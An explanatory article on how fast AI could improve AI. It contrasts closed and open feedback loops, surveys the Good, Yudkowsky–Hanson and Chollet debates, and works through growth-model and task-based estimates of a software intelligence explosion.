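# How fast AI can improve AI: models with closed and open feedback loops

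## What closed and open feedback loops mean in AI research

Recursive self-improvement is any process in which better artificial intelligence (AI) helps to produce still better AI. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists have written about it since the 1960s, mostly as a hypothetical, but it now describes part of the ordinary work at AI companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase by May 2026. How much this speeds up AI progress is unsettled and depends largely on what the process needs from outside. If AI can keep improving from its own output, progress could speed up greatly in a short time. If each improvement has to wait for new chips, fresh data or a human decision, those set the pace, unless AI speeds them up as well.

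### One trip round the loop

Suppose a company wants its next model to match the current one with less computing power. A researcher gives that goal to the current model, which runs as an agent, meaning that it can execute code and act on the results without a person directing each step. The model rewrites part of the training code, compares the new version with the old in a few dozen small training runs, discards most of its changes and tries others. People then decide which results to believe, which changes to test at larger scale and which lines of work to abandon. The company uses the changes that pass these checks in one large training run, with thousands of chips and a great deal of data, to produce a successor. Researchers give the successor the next goal.

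This division of work follows Anthropic's account of its own laboratory. The company, judging its own product, reports that Claude can already match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goals. The generation time is the time from an improvement in AI to its use in making the next one. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls it a neglected parameter. It matters because a loop that returns a small gain every month may well improve AI faster than one that returns a large gain every two years.

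Some of the inputs to a trip around the loop come from inside it: the code, the training recipe and the model that does the work. Other industries supply the chips and electricity from outside, and people supply working hours. The data come partly from outside, as text that people wrote or measurements of the world, but a model can also generate some of its own training data, which counts as inside.

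The feedback loop uses chips at three points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives each use a letter. Training compute (T) trains the model that the company releases. Experimental compute (E) goes to the small comparison runs. Inference compute (K) runs the AI that is doing the research. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time, so running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for their experiments. Most of the total seems to go to experiments, since one estimate the paper cites puts final training runs at only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share that goes to K.

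### What makes a loop closed or open

A feedback loop is closed when AI improves AI while every outside input stays fixed, with the same people, the same chips and no new data from outside. A closed loop can include 500 human researchers, as long as no more are hired. It can speed up only if the AI gets better, or if the AI needs less compute to run, so that the same chips can run more copies of it.

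A feedback loop is open when it also draws on outside inputs, which may grow on their own, stay scarce while everything else speeds up, or grow because AI improves. An analyst can describe the same company as a closed or an open loop, depending on what they hold fixed.

Control engineers use "open" and "closed" differently. An open-loop system has no feedback, like a heater on a timer that runs for an hour whatever the temperature. A thermostat is closed-loop because it measures the room's temperature and adjusts the heating in response. By that definition, every step described above is closed-loop, including those that depend on chip factories and human researchers.

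People who ask whether the loop is "closed" may be asking how many humans take part, whether the outside inputs grow, or whether any such growth happens because AI improves. The answers to these three questions can vary almost independently, as four imaginary companies show.

| Imaginary company | People in the loop | Do outside inputs grow? | Because AI improves? | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 researchers, a fixed stock of chips | Many | No | – | Closed |
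| No researchers, a fixed stock of chips | None | No | – | Closed |
| No researchers, a government doubles the chips every year | None | Yes | No | Open |
| 500 researchers, sales of the company's AI pay for more chips | Many | Yes | Yes | Open |

The first question, whether people remain in the loop, gets most of the attention. Anthropic uses the heading "Closing the loop" for a future stage in which agents build and train models themselves, and much of the machine-learning literature similarly grades systems from a human in the loop to fully closed. But a company could remove every person from the loop and still depend on deliveries of chips. Anthropic expects that the pace would then depend on how much compute is available or how quickly AI finds ways to use it better.

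The answer to the third question depends partly on where one draws the loop's boundary. When sales of AI pay for chips, an analyst can include the chips in a slower loop that runs through the company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues regard this as "self-evidently already occurring" at the level of single firms. An even wider boundary would include the whole economy.

No leading AI company runs a closed loop. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues put growth at two- to threefold a year for staff at leading laboratories over 2023–2025, and at about 3.3-fold a year for the total stock of AI chips. The closed loop is a thought experiment about how fast progress would go if companies stopped adding chips and staff, and it is useful because it isolates what AI itself contributes. Since nobody can observe this at a real frontier company, any claim about it has to come from a model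 or a much smaller experiment.

### Whether a system can improve alone

The mathematician Irving John Good gave the argument for an intelligence explosion its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The argument takes up only a short passage. Much of the paper is about memory and meaning in the brain, because Good thought designers would need to understand more about human brains or human thought before they could build the first such machine.

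Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably". Even if each machine can design a better one, the first improvement might take a month of work, the next one of the same size two months, and the next four. The machines would keep improving forever, but ever more slowly, so there would be no explosion. Good needs a further premise about how much design ability each gain in intelligence brings. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of quotations, includes a candidate that the philosopher David Chalmers named the proportionality thesis in 2010. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This is an empirical claim and may be false. Cunningham and colleagues reply to Good that full automation of research need not lead to an explosion if ideas get harder to find or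 some necessary input fails to keep up.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how fast AI could improve AI on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. Their collected exchanges run to more than 700 pages. The field's word "foom", for AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly, comes from these exchanges.

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the observation that people's discoveries help them make more discoveries, but the human brain has hardly changed in ten thousand years. An AI that can redesign the system making the discoveries removes that constant. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, uses money to explain the difference between a one-time gain and a strong feedback loop. A friend with a steady salary buys one bond that pays $500 a year. The friend's total earnings still rise in a straight line, only slightly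 more steeply, because the bond raises annual income just once. A strong feedback loop requires accumulated earnings to keep raising earning power, year after year. If earning power rises in proportion to the accumulated sum, the sum grows exponentially. An output y that used to depend on time, y = F(t), now determines its own rate of change, dy/dt = F(y).

According to a summary of Yudkowsky's *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), a process that can make real progress in improving other processes should either level off or improve explosively ("foom") once it is turned on itself, and is very unlikely to produce anything that looks like progress at the human scale. In the discussion under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky conceded that most AIs will not take off, and that a function that feeds back into itself can stay stuck for a billion years if its output is flat or bounded. His example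 was a self-optimising compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Running the compiler on its own code makes it faster, but the faster compiler produces the same output as before, so a second round gains nothing. A commenter in the same thread objected that it is an open question which AIs, if any, would be described by the equation with feedback.

According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Hanson expected the AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, with many people improving many technologies. Each technology becomes a starting point for others, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. In one of his contributions to the debate, Hanson asks the reader to consider, as an investor, what it would take to believe the business plan of a firm called UberTool. The firm has a set of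 tools that are good for improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself, in a "closed self-improvement process", until it is strong enough to take over the world. Ordinary toolmakers rely on tools that thousands of other firms make, so a firm that cut itself off would normally fall behind.

Hanson also thought progress could be fast. In a 2008 article that Cunningham quotes, he suggested that the world economy's doubling time, now about 15 years, might shrink to between a week and a month. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about where the boundary of the loop lies. Yudkowsky put it around a single system or project, while Hanson put it around the economy.

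Later theory partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a closed loop grows at a steady exponential rate only if its feedback balances exactly. Growth slows if the feedback is weaker and accelerates if it is stronger. This is close to Yudkowsky's claim that steady growth is improbable. But "flatline" is too strong a word for what happens when feedback is weak, because progress can continue for decades at a falling rate. Steady growth is also no longer improbable when outside inputs grow too, as they do in the economy Hanson describes.

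In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued against the idea of a self-contained mind. He held that intelligence belongs to a system made up of a brain, a body, an environment and a culture, and that improving the brain alone soon stops helping. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had few words, no writing and few problems to practise on. Chollet expected superhuman AI to be built by civilisation as a whole rather than by any single mind, human or artificial. He also argued that self-reinforcing loops are common, for example in science, empires and investments, and that they produce linear progress or an S-shaped curve because some other part of the system becomes the bottleneck. In science, for instance, each generation spends longer on training and works in a narrower field.

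Yudkowsky replied passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked. He agreed that a mind needs some experience of its environment, but argued that this doesn't mean it needs a lot or that gathering it takes long. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch by playing itself and after three days surpassed all the knowledge of the game that human players had accumulated.

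AlphaGo Zero was probably the cleanest closed loop built by then, and it refutes the general claim that no single system can advance faster than a culture. It is weaker evidence about AI research. In Go, a program can generate as many games as its chips can play, and the rules immediately determine who won. No such rules determine whether a new training method works, so somebody has to run an experiment, which uses chips.

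Yudkowsky answered Chollet's claim that real systems do not grow exponentially by citing the record of world economic output. That record is a valid counterexample, but it is not evidence for a closed loop, because the numbers of people and machines grew along with output. Yudkowsky partly acknowledges this when he notes that every necessary input must have kept up, or that the economy found a way around any that didn't.

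In his reply, Yudkowsky disputed Chollet's statement that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and have access to computers but to no new physics or biology experiments, and he thought the next version of their software would arrive sooner. He guessed that their research might go only 50 times faster, because they would still wait for their experiments. He also guessed that giving researchers who think at normal speed chips that are a thousand times faster would speed up research by at most a factor of 5.

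In an interview that AI Podcast Clips published as *François Chollet*, Chollet agreed that one can "absolutely accelerate any problem-solving process" and that recursive self-improvement is real. He denied only that it typically ends in an explosion, because changing one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks exist, so the two disagree mainly about how much the scarce inputs hold back the plentiful ones. Yudkowsky had already moved toward this quantitative question in a 2013 report on what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better a mind one gets by using the work of existing minds to design new ones.

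### Rival definitions, and a term that avoids them

Part of the continuing argument is about words. In a note for METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill observe that everyone uses "recursive self-improvement" for feedback from a model's capabilities to the making of better models. Beyond that, usage splits:

- Some, among them Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply the term to any such feedback.
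- The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.
- Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's piece, mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy.

In a newsletter issue from the same month, which Cunningham quotes, Clark distinguishes that "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity speeds up and the gains compound.

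"Recursive self-improvement" also has an older meaning. In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote of a "seed AI" that understands and modifies itself, and some readers still take the term that way. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls this the hard kind, in which a system gives itself a new and more efficient design while keeping its memories and goals. In the easy kind, AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. Current systems are much nearer to the easy kind. Claude, for example, helps a company train the next network but does not rewrite the one it runs on.

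Because definitions of recursive self-improvement differ, news reports that it has started and reports that it has not can both be right. By the loosest definition, it has gone on for as long as engineers have used computers to design computers, but by Anthropic's it has not begun ("We are not there yet").

Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid the term in technical use and speak of self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up although no outside input grows. The definition does not specify how many people are involved. A company with a fixed staff could meet it while its researchers still choose every experiment, and a fully automated company could fail to meet it if ideas became harder to find faster than its AI became better at finding them. For full automation they use a separate concept, automatability, which AI reaches when it can make technological improvements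 at least as good as human researchers' at equal cost. Companies might keep their researchers even then, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

"Intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which happens in certain equations but will never be observed. Most other writers mean a speed-up that fits years of progress into months or less, and the phrase is best read that way when it has no qualifier.

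### Algorithmic efficiency and elasticity

Algorithmic efficiency (A) is one way to measure whether progress is speeding up. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so if a better recipe halves the compute, A doubles. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between then and 2026, the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700, so on this measure A rose 700-fold. They add that a fuller account would also look at what models can do, and would allow for gains that differ between small and large models. A is the natural quantity to follow in a closed loop because it can rise without any new chips.

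The other tool is elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more experimental compute lets a company find algorithmic improvements 0.4% faster, the elasticity is 0.4. If it stays at 0.4 over a wide range, doubling the compute multiplies the pace by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, and ten times the compute multiplies it by about 2.5.

Yudkowsky's 2017 guesses can be converted into elasticities, which somebody could check. He guessed that a thousandfold increase in chip speed would yield at most a fivefold gain, which implies an elasticity of at most 0.23, and that a thousandfold increase in thinking speed would yield a fiftyfold gain, which implies an elasticity of 0.57. The conversion assumes that the elasticity is constant across the range, which bottlenecks make doubtful.

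Economists often combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single index, research effort (R), so that one elasticity covers them all. However many inputs a model has, whether growth in a closed loop accelerates depends on how much a 1% rise in A changes the flow of new improvements, counting every path inside the loop and holding outside inputs fixed. If the flow rises by more than 1%, the growth rate of A increases, and it keeps increasing for as long as the elasticity of the flow with respect to A stays above one.

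## Growth models of a closed software loop

Economists developed an equation for the flow of new improvements in whole economies decades before AI could do any research. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) applies it to a loop in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how soon progress might become ten times faster. Both papers find that an intelligence explosion is possible, but they are not independent, because Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the second.

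### Ideas as a product of research

Older growth theory took technology as given, something that improved for reasons outside the economy. The economist Paul Romer, in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), made it a product of paid research. An idea differs from a machine in that any number of people can use it at once, so every researcher can build on the whole stock of ideas. Romer therefore made the flow of new ideas proportional both to research effort R and to the existing stock A:

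dA/dt = δ · R · A

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and the constant δ measures how productive researchers are. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δR, so a staff of fixed size produces steady exponential growth, and doubling the staff doubles the growth rate.

The twentieth century did not go that way. As Eth and Davidson note, the number of researchers grew exponentially while economic growth stayed roughly constant. Charles Jones, another economist, accounted for this in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) by putting an exponent on each input. Without the constant, his equation is:

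dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well research divides among many people. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find improvements twice as fast. Economists usually assume a lower value, because people who work at the same time duplicate one another's results and have to coordinate. At λ = 0.5, doubling the rate of improvements takes four times as many researchers.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Jones's equation the growth rate of A is R^λ · A^(−β), so if β is 1 and effort stays fixed, every doubling of A halves the growth rate. Romer's equation is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0, which means that researchers never get in each other's way and ideas never get harder to find.

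Economists call Jones's theory semi-endogenous growth. Progress still comes from research, but steady progress needs research effort that keeps growing. When A doubles, the term A^(−β) shrinks by a factor of 2^β, and effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) to keep progress steady. If we define the returns to research as r = λ/β, this factor is 2^(1/r). Each time A doubles, effort has to quadruple if r is 0.5 but rise by only 41% if r is 2.

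If effort grows by a steady 10% a year, A eventually grows at about r times 10%, so analysts can estimate r by dividing the historical growth rate of A by that of effort. Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, which gives the same value when effort grows exponentially.

### When AI does all the research

Suppose AI replaces every researcher and the company stops buying chips. If better software halves the computing power that one AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Research effort is then proportional to A, or R = kA, where k depends on the number of chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

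dA/dt = (kA)^λ · A^(1−β) = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r > 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. Steady growth requires effort to multiply by 2^(1/r) whenever A doubles, and the loop multiplies it by exactly 2. That is more than enough if r is above one and too little if r is below one. The number of chips appears only in k, so more chips make the loop faster but do not determine whether it speeds up or slows down.

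Eth and Davidson illustrate the regimes with λ set to 1 and a first doubling that takes one month. The table adds the borderline case.

| Returns to research | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in days | Time for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 35% longer | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | About 10 months |
| r = 1 | The same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 5 months |
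| r = 3 | 37% shorter | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | About 2.4 months |

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the slowing case "fizzle" and the accelerating case "foom", terms borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Despite its name, a fizzle can begin with fast progress. At r = 0.7, the software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year, which Eth and Davidson very roughly compare to the field's current yearly gain from software, chips and spending combined. The slowdown would be obvious only in later years.

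At r = 3, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into about 82 days, at which point the equation gives an infinite A. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord notes that some factor the equation leaves out would become dominant before then, and that under other equations growth accelerates forever without A reaching infinity.

It would be a coincidence for r to equal exactly one. But Eth and Davidson suggest that people could still keep the rate of progress roughly constant by restricting research when progress seems too fast and lifting the restrictions when it seems too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

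With Romer's values for λ and β, full automation would guarantee the intelligence explosion that Good expected, because each doubling would take half as long as the one before.

r determines the direction of the change, but its size depends on λ−β. A loop with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 and a loop with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25 both have r = 2, but each doubling takes 71% as long as the last in the first loop and 84% as long in the second. An estimate of r alone is therefore not enough to predict how sudden an explosion would be.

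Ord uses r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β rather than for the returns to research. The two quantities are easy to confuse because both exceed one exactly when λ exceeds β, and they are equal when β is 1. For λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, however, Ord's r is 1.25 and the returns to research are 2. When Ord's r is zero, A rises in a straight line, whereas zero returns to research mean no progress at all.

### Counting a better AI as more AI workers

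Setting R = kA in Jones's equation closes the loop. How believable this assumption is depends on what A measures, and Chan and colleagues consider two cases.

In one model, every software improvement reduces the compute needed to run an AI system of a given ability. If A measures this inference efficiency, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers of the same quality, so research effort is proportional to A almost by definition.

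In the other case, every improvement reduces the compute needed to train a system of a given ability. The company uses the gain to train a more capable model on the same chips. This gives it better researchers, whereas the first case gave it more researchers. To recover R = kA, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

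To relax the assumption, suppose a doubling of A multiplies research effort by 2^m. The growth rate then varies as A^(λm−β), and the loop accelerates only if r times m is above one. This means r must exceed 1.43 if m is 0.7, but only 0.67 if m is 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues reach the same kind of condition by splitting m into two elasticities, one from efficiency to capabilities and one from capabilities to research effort.

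The value of m could be large. Chan and colleagues point out that a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case a gain in ability is worth more than the same percentage gain in numbers. Ord makes a related point about models in which A is only computational efficiency. These models describe an "efficiency explosion", or a "labour explosion", in which the AI never becomes more intelligent. Ord regards them as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on its own intelligence.

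The lower bound is uncertain. The link from A to research effort is well founded for inference efficiency, so the bound would hold if someone had measured r for inference efficiency and found it above one. But the existing estimates for AI research use training efficiency, and according to Chan and colleagues, nobody knows how similar the returns are under the two measures.

### The argument for a software-only explosion

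Eth and Davidson start from an AI that can do every task in AI research, from choosing questions to testing results, and ask what happens if the stock of hardware stays constant from then on. They argue that the research workforce would jump suddenly, followed by a feedback loop that may or may not keep accelerating.

The jump occurs because training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a frontier model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this number would reach many millions within a few years. Chan and colleagues make a similar estimate from data on use. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In tests of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing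 the daily total by the tokens per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million.

This arithmetic assumes that an AI with expert ability would need no more compute to run than today's systems, but it might need far more. Eth and Davidson consider an AI that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so 10 million copies would at first do the work of a few thousand people. They expect efficiency gains to reduce the compute needed soon afterwards.

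Eth and Davidson's rough, cautious guess is that the extra workers would shorten the doubling time of AI efficiency from about six months to one or two. If the workforce grows a thousandfold and research goes only three to six times faster, λ is between 0.16 and 0.26, unless some other input is holding the researchers back. With λ that low, each doubling in an explosion could be at most about 16% shorter than the last, even if ideas never got harder to find. The 37% in the table above assumes λ = 1. So either the initial jump would be much larger than they guess, or the later acceleration would be gentler than in their illustration, or a scarce input such as compute for experiments is already slowing research substantially.

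A toy model illustrates the feedback loop. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and efficiency doubles after two papers, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months. If the one after that needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers required triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

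If the second doubling instead needs three papers, 1.5 times as many as the first, two researchers finish them in a month and a half. Each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the total time converges on eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, r is 0.63 in the slowing version and 1.71 in the accelerating one.

Eth and Davidson guess from the record of software progress that r is currently between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop with constant hardware, because computing power was growing quickly during the period on record, and researchers may have needed the extra chips to make that progress. They argue that AI researchers could find ways around both this possible need for more chips and the months it takes to train each new model, for example by learning more from small experiments or by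 using some of the efficiency gains to shorten training.

They conclude that a software-only explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant and nobody intervenes. The argument establishes that an explosion is possible with constant hardware, contrary to what sceptics had often assumed. It gives much weaker support for the claim that an explosion is likely, because the range from 0.5 to 2 includes values above and below 1, and its lower end depends on a judgement about compute rather than a measurement.

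### From full automation to a tenfold faster pace

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would speed up if λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of central estimates for three subfields of AI research. With these values, the returns to research are about 1.39, and λ−β is 0.39.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. The paper gives the first doubling a length of 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast software alone now doubles training efficiency. The second takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. Rounding up to nine doublings, the lengths add up to:

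4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. In the same equation, A reaches infinity after 19 months, less than two months later. The equation has to fail by then, so the tenfold figure depends on assuming that it still holds so close to that point.

The 17 months begin on the day AI takes over all the research, whenever that is. The estimate uses today's pace of progress as its starting point, so it leaves out the jump in the workforce. Each later doubling time is proportional to the first, so if full automation had already cut the first doubling time to one month, the tenfold speed-up would take a little under four months.

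A value of 1.40 for λ is odd, because it would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. Economists introduced λ to describe how researchers get in each other's way. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, for instance, restrict λ to at most one in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), treating it as a possible penalty for working in parallel. The next table shows how the result changes if λ is 1 with the same r, and if the acceleration is half as strong.

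| λ−β | Doublings of A until the pace is ten times faster | Total gain in A | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (as published) | 8.5 | About 370-fold | 17 |
| 0.28 (λ = 1, same r) | 11.9 | About 3,900-fold | 23 |
| 0.195 (half as strong) | 17 | About 130,000-fold | 32 |

The time a loop takes to become ten times faster is not very sensitive to the exponent, and even the weakest loop in the table gets there in under three years. However, the required gain in efficiency is extremely sensitive to the exponent, and it shows how much room for improvement each version assumes.

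### Whether the software has that much room

The 700-fold gain in efficiency since GPT-2 amounts to about nine and a half doublings. The published calculation needs a 370-fold gain, which is about one doubling less and therefore not absurd. But researchers made the earlier gains while their supply of chips was growing quickly, and for a model that was small compared with those of just a few years later. The loop in the last row of the table would need a gain almost 200 times as large as the GPT-2 one, with no new chips.

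Both papers accept that r must eventually fall below one as software approaches the limit of what a given machine can physically do. Eth and Davidson argue that this limit is probably far above the level of the first AI that can automate research. They see no reason why human intelligence should be near the maximum, since humans are probably just the first species on Earth able to do science. They also expect training such an AI to take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that training can become much more efficient.

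That argument concerns the overall limit, but parts of the software may reach their own limits much earlier. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chip. If kernels already run at 50% of the possible efficiency, they can improve only by a factor of two. Gains are also limited when a task has two parts that use equal amounts of compute and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that part no longer needed any compute, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI starts to improve the other part.

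### Whether r stays constant

The equation has constant exponents, so it assumes that each doubling of A is harder than the last by the same factor. Eth and Davidson defend this assumption partly with a theoretical argument. Suppose a field contains many separate problems, and about as many take 10 hours as take 100 or 1,000. Each tenfold increase in total work then solves a similar number of new problems. If each solution improves the software by some percentage, A rises by a constant factor for every tenfold increase in work.

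They also point to technologies such as transistors and solar panels, whose costs have fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, over several orders of magnitude. Cumulative production differs from cumulative research, though, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that most of their support for a constant r is speculative or indirect. They list this assumption among the more plausible places for a mistake that would overturn their analysis.

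Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked such models against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an explosion. The equation allows any speed given enough researchers, but some problems have to be solved in sequence, and adding researchers doesn't make hardware run faster.

The more specific worry is that r was higher in the past than it would be in a closed loop. Some software improvements are useful only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, brings large gains when training compute is high and fairly small ones when it is low. Each new generation of chips may have made more easy improvements possible, as Eth and Davidson also suggest, and a company with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of those available at its scale. Chan and colleagues also list factors that point to a higher r. For example, most estimates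 leave out improvements made after the main training run and those made by giving a model better tools. The factors that point to a lower r seem more serious for a closed loop, because its compute is fixed by definition.

A falling r matters even if it never drops below one during the period in question. If λ−β in the published example declines steadily from 0.39 to zero over the same 8.5 doublings, the pace of progress peaks at about 3.2 times the starting pace instead of reaching ten times. Progress would still accelerate with no growth in outside inputs, but hardly enough to compress years into months.

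### What full automation leaves out

R = kA holds only if AI does all the work of researchers and nothing else limits what they achieve. Chan and colleagues say they ignore compute and data bottlenecks for simplicity. Whitfill and Wu's equation has the same form as Jones's, but replaces R with a function of research compute and cognitive labour. With compute fixed, doubling labour doubles this combined effort only if labour can fully substitute for compute.

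The same problem arises if people still have to do even a small part of the research. Effort then no longer rises in proportion to A, and m falls below one. How far m falls depends on the size of that part and on whether AI can find a way to do without it.

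## Task-based models and the work that stays with humans

If AI takes over 90% of the work in an AI laboratory and people keep the other 10%, research could speed up a hundredfold or hardly at all. The result depends on how well extra AI work can make up for a shortage of human work, and on whether the displaced researchers can help with the remaining tasks. Economists study both questions with task-based models, which treat production or research as a list of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people.

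### From production to research

In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira described production as a list of tasks that workers do until somebody automates them. In this model, automating more tasks permanently raises growth, because output pays for new machines and machines do more of the work. If technology improves by 1% a year, output per worker grows by 1.5% a year when machines do a third of the tasks and by 2% when they do half. Automation also raises the share of income that goes to the machines' owners. Neither prediction fits the twentieth century, when engineers automated a great deal of work but growth and the division of income between capital and labour stayed roughly stable.

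Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested in 2016 that people may invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, starts instead from Baumol's cost disease. When machines make some goods very cheaply, those goods shrink as a share of the economy, and whatever is still slow and expensive to make takes up a larger share. In one of the paper's simulations, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year until they do almost everything, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income.

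Aghion and colleagues then applied the framework to research. Machines already do some research tasks, such as sequencing genomes or solving equations, and AI may take over many more. If the tasks depend on one another, the slow ones limit the pace of discovery, just as they limit output.

### The substitution formula

The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily the output of one task makes up for a lack of another. Let X be the output of a single task, scaled so that every task starts at 1. Research effort R is then:

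R = (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The formula raises the output of each task to the power ρ, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/ρ. Economists call it the constant-elasticity formula because the elasticity σ stays the same however much of each task gets done.

When σ is close to zero, R is approximately the smallest X. A laboratory with unlimited code but only one reviewer then progresses no faster than a laboratory with just enough code to keep that reviewer busy. At σ = 0.5, R behaves like the speed of a project whose steps are done in sequence, where speeding up a step saves at most the time it used to take. For any σ below one, R stays finite even if the output of some tasks becomes unlimited.

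At σ = 1 the ceiling disappears. The tasks multiply together, so unlimited output of any one of them makes R unlimited, although R is still zero if any task goes undone. When σ is above one, the laboratory can leave tasks out, because doing enough of the others makes up for them. Aghion and colleagues regard σ below one as the natural case for research. With σ above one, the accumulation of machines would be enough to make growth explode under fairly general conditions, even without further automation.

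Now suppose that 100 researchers each do one of 100 equally important tasks, and AI takes over 90 of the tasks with unlimited output. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so an unlimited X raised to the power ρ is zero, and the 90 tasks no longer hold anything up. If the displaced researchers move to the other ten tasks, each of those now has ten people instead of one. For any automated share s, the gain has two parts:

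(1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)) × 1/(1−s) = (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

The first part comes from no longer waiting for the automated tasks, and the second from having more people on each remaining task. With s = 0.9 and σ near zero, the first part is 1 and the second is 10, so research effort rises tenfold. At σ = 0.5, both parts are 10, so effort rises a hundredfold. For example, in the step-by-step project, automating 90 of the 100 one-day steps cuts the total time from 100 days to ten, and putting ten people on each remaining step cuts it to one.

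If the displaced researchers cannot move, only the first part remains. The table shows how much difference this makes, with brackets around the gain when they do not move.

| Share of tasks AI does without limit | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 (1) | 2.7 (1.3) | 4 (2) |
| 90% | 10 (1) | 27 (2.7) | 100 (10) |
| 99% | 100 (1) | 720 (7.2) | 10,000 (100) |

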